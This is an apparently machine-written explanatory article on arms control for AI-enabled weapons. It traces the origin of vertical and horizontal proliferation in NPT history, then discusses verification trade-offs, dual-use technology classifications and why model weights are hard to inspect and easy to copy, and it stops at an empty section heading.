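# Vertical and horizontal arms control for AI weapons: limits on major powers, smaller states and armed groups

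## Two directions of arms control, and what counts as an AI weapon

Arms control means limiting weapons, or what armed forces may do with them, by agreement or by a state's own choice. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes it as "political or legal constraints" on how states deploy their military means. The lexicon distinguishes arms control from disarmament, which reduces the level of arms or bans a whole category of them. Arms control need not make anyone weaker. It can cap the number or quality of weapons, restrict exports, require rivals to share information about their forces, or ban certain methods of warfare.

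Vertical arms control limits the number, quality or use of a weapon by states that already have it. The standard example is the treaties that capped US and Soviet long-range missiles. Horizontal arms control limits the spread of a weapon to states or groups that do not have it, for instance through export controls. Both now matter for AI weapons. The United States, China and Russia have the largest military AI programmes, smaller states buy or build their own weapons, and armed groups (militias, insurgents, terrorist organisations, cartels) now fight with cheap drones. Limits on AI weapons are hard to enforce because much of the weapon is software, which anyone can copy and inspectors can barely see.

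### Where the two words come from

The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" come from nuclear policy, where they describe proliferation. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a guide by the Federation of American Scientists, defines horizontal proliferation as the spread of nuclear weapons to countries without them, and vertical proliferation as the improvement of existing stockpiles. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101.org, also counts growth in the number of weapons as vertical proliferation.

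Concern about horizontal proliferation came first. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to study the dangers of "further dissemination" of nuclear weapons. People then worried that the weapons would spread through alliances. The United States was placing nuclear artillery in Europe under "dual key" arrangements, in which Americans kept the warheads and allied armies held the guns. Aiken wanted states with nuclear weapons to stop passing them on and all other states to forgo them. He thought the superpowers' own arsenals were a danger, but one the world had "managed to live with", and he refused to make a treaty conditional on disarmament. Forty-four states, including the United States, abstained, and he withdrew the text. The General Assembly adopted a later version in 1961.

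By the mid-1960s many states without nuclear weapons wanted to set that condition. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, describes how eight non-aligned countries drafted Resolution 2028, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1965 by 93 votes to none. The resolution called for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and for a treaty that would be a step towards disarmament. The eight disagreed about what the balance meant. India and Sweden wanted the nuclear powers to accept limits at the same time as everyone else, while others would have settled for limits later. Pakistan, which abstained, found the principles so vague that they sounded like platitudes.

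Both words appear together in an Indian complaint from this period. In a report on a seminar held in New Delhi in November 1966, Sondhi (1967) describes India's then vice-president, Zakir Husain, as regretting that the great powers cared only about "horizontal proliferation" and overlooked "vertical proliferation", meaning the superpowers' growing stockpiles. Sondhi paraphrases the speech and published the report almost a year later, so the wording may be his own, and neither man necessarily coined the terms. Using "proliferation" for both was clearly meant to accuse the superpowers as well as the states they were trying to restrain.

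India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, made the same case without using the words "vertical" and "horizontal". He said that further proliferation was "only the consequence of past and present proliferation", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He also distinguished "dissemination", the transfer of weapons and know-how, from "proliferation proper", the manufacture of weapons, and objected that the draft treaty banned manufacture only for states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. His distinction also applies to AI weapons, since a state may buy one or write the software itself, and a ban on sales doesn't prevent a state from writing its own. By 1980, Shaker could write of halting the spread of nuclear weapons "vertically and horizontally" without explaining the terms.

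The treaty that came out of these talks, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Every member keeps a right to peaceful nuclear technology and may withdraw from the treaty. Article VI adds the vertical element, a commitment to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation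 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, calls it the most widely adhered-to international security agreement.

The NPT does not cap any state's arsenal; Washington and Moscow capped theirs in separate treaties. *International Nuclear Controls* ties Articles I to III to the early fear of spread and most of the rest to a later fear of superpower build-up, and argues that the two concerns are at odds. This division can mislead, because Article I binds the states that have nuclear weapons even though its purpose is horizontal. The direction of a limit depends on whose arsenal it is meant to restrict, so a major power can accept any number of horizontal limits without giving up any of its own weapons.

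### What an AI weapon is made of

An AI weapon is a weapon that depends on AI software, including the trained model inside it, to find, choose or attack targets. It has a physical platform, the software that runs on it, and the data and computing power that support the software. Limits could apply to any of these, but their chances of success would differ greatly.

The platform is the airframe or hull with its engine, sensors and warhead. Arms controllers know how to limit platforms. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe the 1990 treaty that set ceilings on conventional military equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But it is hard to tell from a platform what software it runs. Sauer (2021) points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that almost any weapon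 can acquire autonomous functions, and that nobody can tell from the outside how far it depends on a human operator.

The software includes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has the file can copy. A limit on the software could restrict which kinds of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, and could require a person to approve each attack. It could also forbid a state to give the weights to others. Nuclear material is easier to inspect because each bomb needs its own supply, whereas the same weights can be copied to ten drones or ten thousand. The IAEA measures this material against a "significant quantity", the amount sufficient for one nuclear explosive, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium-239 or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235.

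The software depends on the recordings used to train the model, the data-centre chips on which developers train it, and the small chips that run it on board the weapon. Export controls can limit access to chips to some extent, because chips can't be copied as easily as data or weights and only a few firms make the most advanced ones. How effective these controls are depends on how much computing the weapon needs, and a model that recognises vehicles in video needs far less than a large language model.

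Some limits apply only to how weapons are used. Sauer favours a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would restrict how a state's commanders fight but not what hardware it could own. He argues that the US–Soviet treaties' method of defining a category of weapon and then counting it does not work for systems whose components are partly intangible and may be in several places at once. That seems right for the software, but less obviously so for the drones themselves, which a treaty could cap without mentioning AI.

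### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and planning software

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted military drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks the target and fires, though the drone may fly itself from one waypoint to the next. Sauer divides an attack into the steps of what armed forces call the targeting cycle: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it, and assessing the result. Diplomats mostly argue about the selecting and engaging steps.

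Autonomous weapons and AI weapons are overlapping but distinct categories. Israel's Harpy is a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then attacks it, and Sauer calls it probably the best existing example of an autonomous weapon. But matching a radar signal is a narrow task that engineers could automate long before modern machine learning. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, can also fire without human input. A drone whose software marks a vehicle on the pilot's screen is an AI weapon because it relies on a trained model to find targets, but it is not autonomous as long as the pilot decides whether to strike.

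Planning software that sifts satellite images, proposes lists of targets to a headquarters or schedules supplies is not a weapon, because officers read its output and decide what to do with it. A limit on AI weapons would not cover it unless the drafters explicitly included it, even though it may affect more lives in a war than any single type of drone. The distinction no longer applies when a headquarters sends the list straight to the drones without anyone reading it, because the program is then choosing the targets.

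### Two meanings of access

"Access" means two things in this field. Inspection access is what an inspected party lets others see of its sites, weapons, code or records. Technology access is a state or group's ability to obtain the hardware, software, models or skills for a weapon.

The NPT negotiators fought over both access to technology and access for inspectors. On technology, a Soviet draft resolution of October 1965, which Shaker reprints, asked states without nuclear weapons to "renounce access to nuclear weapons in any form whatsoever". On inspections, Aiken conceded that non-nuclear states might resent opening their plants while the nuclear powers kept theirs shut. *International Nuclear Controls* recounts that he told them to welcome inspections anyway, as a trial run for wider agreements, including ones that would bind the superpowers. Trivedi disagreed, telling the Eighteen-Nation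 Committee on Disarmament that inspections should cover all states alike and that if any states deserved suspicion, it was the powerful and armed ones.

For software, verification conflicts with horizontal limits, which restrict what would-be users can obtain. Inspectors need more access to verify compliance, but an inspector who is allowed to read a weapon's model weights could also copy them.

### Four cases on the line

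Suppose a major power sells autonomous drones to a small ally. The ally gains a weapon it lacked, so a rule against the sale is horizontal. But if the seller had also accepted a cap on its own drones, the sale would lower its count while leaving the drones on its side in a war, and the other parties to the cap would want them counted. NATO's nuclear arrangements raised the same problem. According to *International Nuclear Controls*, the Soviet Union opposed the 1959 version of the Irish resolution because it would have let the United States move nuclear weapons to Europe so long as it "retained control" of them. Control then meant custody of the warhead. For a drone, it may mean the power to update or disable the software after delivery. A seller can keep or give up that power, and outsiders would struggle to establish which it had done.

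Ukraine is hard to classify for a different reason. Its military AI programme is small beside those of the United States or China, yet Russian jamming has pushed its firms to field drones that steer themselves onto a target over the last stretch of flight, after the pilot has picked it and the radio link has failed. Because Ukraine already has the weapon, a limit on its arsenal would by definition be vertical, although "restraint by the major powers" does not describe it well. Israel has been in a similar position for decades with the Harpy. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that set off a nuclear explosion before a set date, and such an explosion is hard to hide. AI weapons have no comparable test, because a state may acquire one by installing a software update.

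When a patron state arms a militia, the spread is clearly horizontal, because the group did not have the weapon before. Iran's support for the Houthi movement in Yemen is a familiar example. UN investigators reported in 2018 that the Houthis' Qasef-1 drone was virtually identical to an Iranian model, the Ababil-T. The Qasef-1 is not an AI weapon, but a patron could supply one by the same route. An armed group cannot join a treaty between states, and FAS notes that terrorist organisations have no territory against which to threaten retaliation. The obligation therefore has to fall on the patron, as it does in Article I of the NPT, which bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". If the patron had also promised not to use the weapon itself, handing it to a militia would evade a vertical limit as well as breach a horizontal one.

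The Shahed drone design spread from Iran to major powers, the reverse of the usual direction. In December 2025 US Central Command announced that it had sent a squadron of one-way attack drones, known as LUCAS, to the Middle East. They cost about $35,000 each and closely resemble Iran's Shahed-136, and press reports say that American engineers worked from a captured one. Russia had already begun building Shaheds on its own soil with Iranian help. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so the Americans took over a platform, and any AI on board is their own addition. A new drone in a major power's arsenal is a matter for vertical arms control, but this design came from a smaller state under heavy sanctions, and export controls that stop technology from leaving the major powers do not restrict designs that reach them from elsewhere.

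### Spread from a few holders and diffusion from many

Sauer avoids the word "proliferation" for autonomous weapons because, to him, it suggests spread from one or a few sources, as with nuclear weapons. He prefers "diffusion", meaning spread in all directions from many sources, because the hardware and software for these weapons are widely available and often commercial. This matters for horizontal arms control. A few states that hold a technology can do much to limit its spread by promising not to share it, as the nuclear-weapon states do in Article I of the NPT. Such promises are less effective when there are many suppliers, because a buyer refused by one can usually go to another.

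The contrast is one of degree, because nuclear technology was also hard to contain. In 1959 Aiken was already warning that power reactors being built in countries without the bomb produced plutonium as a by-product, and that governments would find it harder and harder to resist the next step. India, whose delegate had insisted in 1967 on the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, set one off in 1974. But a bomb required a few kinds of plant that were difficult to build, and Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that these gaseous-diffusion, chemical-separation and centrifuge plants were the proper objects of control.

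Sauer says that AI weapons technology is widely available but gives little measurement to support this, and his claim fits some parts of the weapon better than others. Airframes, cameras and open-weight models (AI models whose weights anyone may download and change) come from many places, but the most advanced chips and recordings of real combat come from only a few. The recordings belong mainly to armies that have fought recently.

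## Why software-based weapons are hard to inspect and easy to copy

A limit on weapons is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether other states are complying. States have often found ways to check on warships and missiles, but have mostly failed to do so for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use. Inspectors learn little about a software-based weapon unless its owner gives them extensive information about it, and anyone who obtains the software can copy it for almost nothing.

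### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they could save both sides money spent on arms races. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspection can remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for this rarity, but can also make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who searches a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected side.

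In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, and they discount the future by a factor δ, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). A either offers B a share or starts a conflict (a war or an arms race), which destroys part of the value. If B accepts the offer, it can try to arm at cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. A detects the attempt with probability τ and never gets a false alarm. B can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves A to rely on satellites and spies. Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

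B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. G is how much better off B would be if it were newly armed than if it were caught and punished. S, on the left, is the surplus that the deal creates over what A and B would get if it collapsed, so it is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, with probability λ, or if it fails and A notices the attempt, with probability τ(1 − λ). Solving for τ gives the lowest detection probability that deters cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

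If B has opened up, a deal must also satisfy

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what a conflict is worth to A after its inspectors have examined B, N is what a conflict is worth to a newly armed B, and C is what B gets if the deal has collapsed and B has closed again. The left-hand side adds what A could get by leaving the deal and exploiting what it has learned to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. (The 1 is the current period's value, which they have already divided.) If the sum exceeds the total available, no division can keep both in the deal. More intrusive inspection raises W, so this security requirement puts a ceiling on τ. When A's own intelligence is too weak to deter cheating, a deal is possible only if the ceiling is at least as high as the minimum.

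If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation, because both sides would save the cost of arming. If A's satellites and spies already detect enough, B can stay closed and the ceiling does not matter. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

### A numerical illustration: a missile silo and a drone fleet

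The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the two conditions. Let δ be 0.9, which makes the stream worth 10. A conflict gives 6 to A and 3 to B and destroys the remaining 1, but a newly armed B would get 7 instead of 3. An attempt to arm uses up 0.1 and succeeds 20% of the time. S is then 1 and G is 4, and A must have at least a 61% chance of detecting cheating in each period.

Suppose the agreement limits missile silos, and A's satellites detect a new one 90% of the time. Now suppose it limits what the software in a fleet of drones may do, and satellites detect violations only 20% of the time. Inspectors have to make up the difference. Assume that every ten percentage points of detection they add also shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from B to A, because someone who has studied the targeting software knows better how to fool it. The last row assumes half this leakage.

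| Object of the limit | Detected without inspectors | Detection A needs | Most that B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 90% | 61% | Does not matter | Deal without inspectors |
| Drone software | 20% | 75% | 51% | No deal |
| Drone software, half the leakage | 20% | 67% | 82% | Deal with inspectors |

A needs more detection for the drones than for the silos because inspections weaken B, giving it more to gain from arming. B's temptation to arm was otherwise the same in all three rows, so the difference comes from what A can see from outside and what its inspectors learn inside.

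### Evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which shows that the cases were important but not that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that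 if inspections had not threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive, but the conclusion about the war also depends on whether the United States, which was already working to remove Saddam, would have settled for disarmament.

The interwar powers capped battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could easily see them. They reached no such deal on aircraft or land forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level".

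The most encouraging case is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final deal gave inspectors less access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In effect, the negotiators had moved from the second row of the table to the third. A later section on verification methods covers whether engineers can do the same for weapons software.

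### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties explain why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to limit than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military version is developed separately, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert the civilian version. The harder it is to tell the two apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and on how much each additional unit costs. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who sees one application learns about many others. In the earlier model, poor distinguishability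 makes the required detection harder to reach, and high integration lowers the limit on how much monitoring a state can accept.

Vaynman and Volpe then classified 24 weapon technologies, from rifles to cyber weapons. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, which gave 29 episodes. They had one hypothesis for each combination of the two properties.

| Combination | Episodes | Expectation | Outcome |
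|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, narrow use | 2: space technology to 1970, long-range rockets from 1970 | Best prospects | Agreements on both |
| Indistinguishable, narrow use | 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, early rockets, early rifles, hypersonic vehicles | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection of a few activities | Agreements on the first three, none on the others |
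| Distinguishable, wide use | 16, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery | Modest prospects, with little or tightly restricted inspection | Many limits, 8 of them without inspectors and 7 with restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable, wide use | 5: drones from 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | Worst prospects | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems |

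They call the last combination the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside this zone because it has few uses. A reactor can serve a weapons programme, so the NPT needed inspectors, but an inspector in a reactor learns almost nothing about the host country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They mentioned no wider military risk, and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

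#### Long-range rockets

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Each superpower used the same types of boosters and the same launch sites for its missiles and its spacecraft, so the Americans wanted each side to declare its booster plants, announce every space launch and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts, since inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about US warheads.

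By the early 1970s, military and civilian rockets had become different. Space launchers had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Vaynman credits this success to better satellites in her paper with Coe, but to the growing difference between the rockets in her paper with Volpe. American intelligence reports give some support to the second explanation. By 1962 the CIA had already located the main Soviet space facilities but could not tell the civilian programme from the military one. By 1971 analysts could do so from the rockets' appearance and development. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their appendix that the differences became easier to see as satellites improved, and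 a single case cannot separate the two causes. The deal probably needed both a visible difference and a camera good enough to see it. This is a problem for controlling AI weapons, because a better camera doesn't help if two drones differ only in their software.

Limits can lapse even on distinguishable weapons, as they did when New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes the treaty as the final binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

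#### Anti-satellite weapons

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, contained no verification provisions. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and much else.

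The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem in principle, but could reveal information that posed "an unacceptable risk".

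This is the strongest case for the theory. The US and Soviet governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987 while their anti-satellite talks were getting nowhere. Bad relations could explain a failure in the early 1980s, but they don't easily explain why the talks failed when other treaties were being signed. The officials involved also gave the reasons that Vaynman and Volpe would expect.

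#### Drones and cyber weapons

Vaynman and Volpe argue that military drones were easy to recognise until 2006 because there were hardly any civilian ones. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence, and by 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Civilian and military models came to share parts, designs and tasks. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which also applies to larger drones, covered only 7% of drone systems by 2012, and states reached no new agreements. The first American licence gives only a rough date for a worldwide change, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that some advanced drones remained almost exclusively military. A treaty limited to those drones might have better prospects than one covering all drones.

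Cyber weapons have been hard to control by agreement since the first computer networks, partly because a bank's security team needs the same tools to test its defences as an attacker needs to break in. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996, but the United States consistently opposed the treaties Russia later proposed at the United Nations.

The evidence is weaker for cyber weapons and drones than for satellites. Vaynman and Volpe count both cases as strong support, but in their case histories they document that no agreement emerged and offer little evidence on whether verification problems were the reason. The United States may simply have wanted to keep its advantage in cyber weapons, and drone manufacturers and their governments wanted exports.

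### Does the framework cover AI?

The classification rests on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe published a codebook and long case histories, but they scored each property only as high or low, weighed the component attributes case by case, and judged how well each outcome fitted their theory. The theory predicts "modest prospects" for the middle categories, which is compatible with either success or failure, so they treat the failure of the 1964 missile freeze as strong support for the same hypothesis that the NPT supports. The theory's prediction for the dead zone is sharper, but that category has only five members.

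AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe leave out anything that cannot be a weapon or weapon platform by itself, including components and technologies that only improve a weapon, such as guidance packages. They exclude information technology for the same reason, except when it is used to attack computers. A trained model that picks out tanks in a video feed looks much more like a guidance package than a warship. In a quick coding of some excluded technologies, they rated semiconductors, satellite navigation and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and widely used. Including these would have made the theory look better, because no treaty limits them. But states had little reason to want such treaties, so Vaynman and Volpe were right to leave them out.

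Their concluding remarks about AI are therefore an extrapolation. They expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges" because military and civilian systems will look alike and any telling differences will be hidden in the code. States will refuse to show that code, they expect, because the same techniques are used in their other weapons and their industries. They suggest limiting and monitoring what states do with AI rather than the capabilities they possess. They admit that a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

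The extrapolation seems sound for software but less so for platforms. A warship with AI in its fire-control system is still recognisable as a warship, so a naval treaty could count it as easily as before.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, writing from the AI company OpenAI, argues that states will want these models throughout their economies to raise productivity, and that the same models will strengthen their armed forces, so a rival will struggle to tell a civilian programme from a military one. Hickey's main addition is to rate distinguishability separately for each part of a system. It is very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for the software of the finished system and high for the hardware. These ratings are one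 author's judgements, but the order is plausible, because a data centre can be used for climate modelling or military planning, while a missile launcher has few civilian uses.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of data, makes the problem worse. It costs far less than the original training, and a state could use it to adapt an openly developed civilian model for targeting. Hickey also points out that inspectors would find it hard to confirm which model a weapon runs, because its owner can easily change the software. Their approval of a drone's software may be out of date after the next update, whereas a count of missiles stays accurate until someone builds or moves one. For reasons like these, Hickey considers limits on weapon platforms more workable than limits on models.

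Hickey's 2024 view that armed forces had integrated foundation models only to a very limited extent is now dated. By June 2026, Rakotoarimanga was reporting that all three major nuclear powers were integrating AI into command and control. By Vaynman and Volpe's logic, this integration makes inspections more dangerous for the host, because the inspected software will have more in common with the rest of its forces.

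AI may also help people monitor agreements. Hickey expects models to sift satellite images and sensor data much faster than analysts can, and calls this the most promising way to improve distinguishability. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that whatever improves monitoring may improve espionage too. The paper judges a new technology by its effect on what states can observe unaided, how well they can demonstrate control over the information they share, and concealment. Better image analysis should make drones easier to find and count, which would help with limits on hardware, but it would not reveal which targets a drone's software accepts.

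### Why software is easy to copy

Most of the cost of software comes before the first copy, when developers collect data, train the model and test it. Further copies cost almost nothing, and someone who steals the model avoids the development cost too. If a hypothetical targeting model cost $20 million to develop, the development cost per drone would fall from $200,000 across 100 drones to $200 across 100,000.

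Hickey notes that model weights fit into relatively small files, which people could move or steal without anyone easily noticing. At two bytes per weight, a small vision model with 25 million weights takes up 50 megabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second transfers in four seconds. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which transfers in about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second. An unusual transfer of that size might set off an alarm in a well-run data centre, but a 50-megabyte file looks like any other and fits easily on a memory card.

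Theft of software is also harder to detect than theft of a warhead. Guards who count warheads will discover that one is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The thief doesn't need to enter a laboratory either, because every drone that steers by its own model carries the weights on board. An army that captures a drone intact may be able to extract them, unless the manufacturer has encrypted the memory or made it erase itself. Software can also spread through use. Vaynman and Volpe observe that once someone has used or exposed an advanced cyber weapon, others can sometimes modify the code and reuse it at very little cost.

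Nobody can reliably recall a file once others have copied it. A government can seize a shipment of weapons, buy back rifles or stop supplying spare parts, but deleting one copy of a model's weights leaves the other copies intact. Developers who publish open-weight models deliberately give up control over the copies, and Hickey notes that users can then undo the models' built-in safety measures. A seller that can still update or disable a weapon's software has more influence, but only over copies that accept its commands.

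A copied model still needs work before it can be used as a weapon. Hickey lists the work needed to turn civilian AI to military use, which includes combining it with suitable hardware, testing it and making it work with existing systems. A thief would have to do much of this too. A model trained on one camera may perform badly with another, and one trained on last year's vehicles may miss vehicles with this year's camouflage. The original developers can retrain it on new recordings from the front, while a thief without such recordings has a copy that performs worse as conditions change. Copying therefore helps a state with its own engineers and drone industry much more than a group that has neither, although cheap fine-tuning reduces this advantage.

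### Which limits suffer most

Software-based weapons are hard to inspect, which is mainly a problem for vertical limits. Rivals that restrain their own forces give up something they could use against each other, so each needs good evidence that the other has done the same. That evidence lies inside the weapons that both most want to protect. Suppliers that agree not to sell a weapon to outsiders have an easier task. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, a state violates such an agreement by selling the weapon, not by buying it, so members need to know about each other's exports but can keep their own arsenals closed to inspection.

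Easy copying mainly weakens horizontal limits, which depend on keeping the software scarce, because a single leak can make it available to everyone. Leaks affect vertical limits less directly, since a major power that has promised to restrain its own forces already has its own models.

Each problem also affects the other kind of limit. Difficulty inspecting software weakens horizontal limits when a supplier cannot tell whether a customer wants it to inspect crops or find vehicles, or when a seller sends the forbidden part as a file, so no shipment crosses a border. Inspecting the buyers instead, as the NPT does, would mean examining software that their whole economy may use, which is much more intrusive than visiting a reactor.

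Copying weakens vertical limits because it makes cheating quicker. A state could keep to a cap on autonomous drones, store the weights, and load them onto thousands of ordinary drones in a crisis. In the model, this raises λ, the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react. If λ rises from 20% to 25% in the numerical illustration, the detection A needs for silos rises from 61% to 85%, which its satellites still achieve. For drone software with half the leakage, A now needs 98% while B can safely allow only 42%, so a deal that was possible before no longer is. Copying also makes disarmament hard to verify. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, but a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors cannot prove that it has no other copy.

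A treaty could restrict the civilian technology along with the weapon, so that any sighting counts as a violation. Coe and Vaynman consider this for the interwar years, when the powers could have avoided having to tell army lorries from civilian ones by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost the civilian use of them. Banning every drone or vision model that could serve a weapon would mean giving up far more than most states would accept, so a treaty would have to cover hardware with little civilian value and leave the software largely unchecked.

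## What major powers might agree to limit, and what they have refused

Rivals have to want an agreement before they will make one, and poor verification can block even an agreement they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied why some attempts to limit weapons since antiquity held and others collapsed. Paul Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Megan Lamberth is a former fellow there. They argue that the outcome depends on desirability, meaning how much states want a limit, and feasibility, meaning whether they could keep to it.

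### Why some limits have held

States weigh a weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off an arms race or tempting someone to strike first. They usually give military value more weight. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more horrible nuclear arsenals because no other weapon gives them the same advantage. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

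Japan's rulers, by contrast, let firearms almost disappear for 250 years. After 1603, having ended the country's civil wars, they put the gunsmiths on the government payroll and ordered hardly any guns. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than two centuries old. A state can apparently give up a useful weapon when no rival threatens it with one, but no major power is in that position today.

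The feasibility of a limit depends on whether it is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to join. In wartime, bans on a whole category of weapon have done better than rules that allow some uses and forbid others. For example, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. Then German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. The US–Soviet missile treaties had much more complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

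Fear of retaliation in kind has done more than legal form to make states respect limits on weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre on the same research, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

These criteria are better for sorting proposals than for predicting their outcomes. Scharre and Lamberth drew them from cases whose outcomes they already knew, and there is no scale for measuring horribleness. They admit they cannot easily explain why soldiers should fear a blinding laser more than a deadly weapon, although the ban on blinding lasers has held so far.

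New weapons are even harder to limit because drafters have to guess how the technology will develop, although a ban is easier before armed forces depend on the weapon. The Hague delegates of 1899 banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban should specify a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details, as the ban on blinding lasers does. This advice is hard to apply to AI weapons, because inspectors struggle to determine what the software is for.

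### Four candidate limits

Scharre and Lamberth rule out a ban on all military AI, comparing it to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". Limits on particular uses are more realistic, though some would require a major power to give up far more than others.

#### AI in nuclear launch decisions

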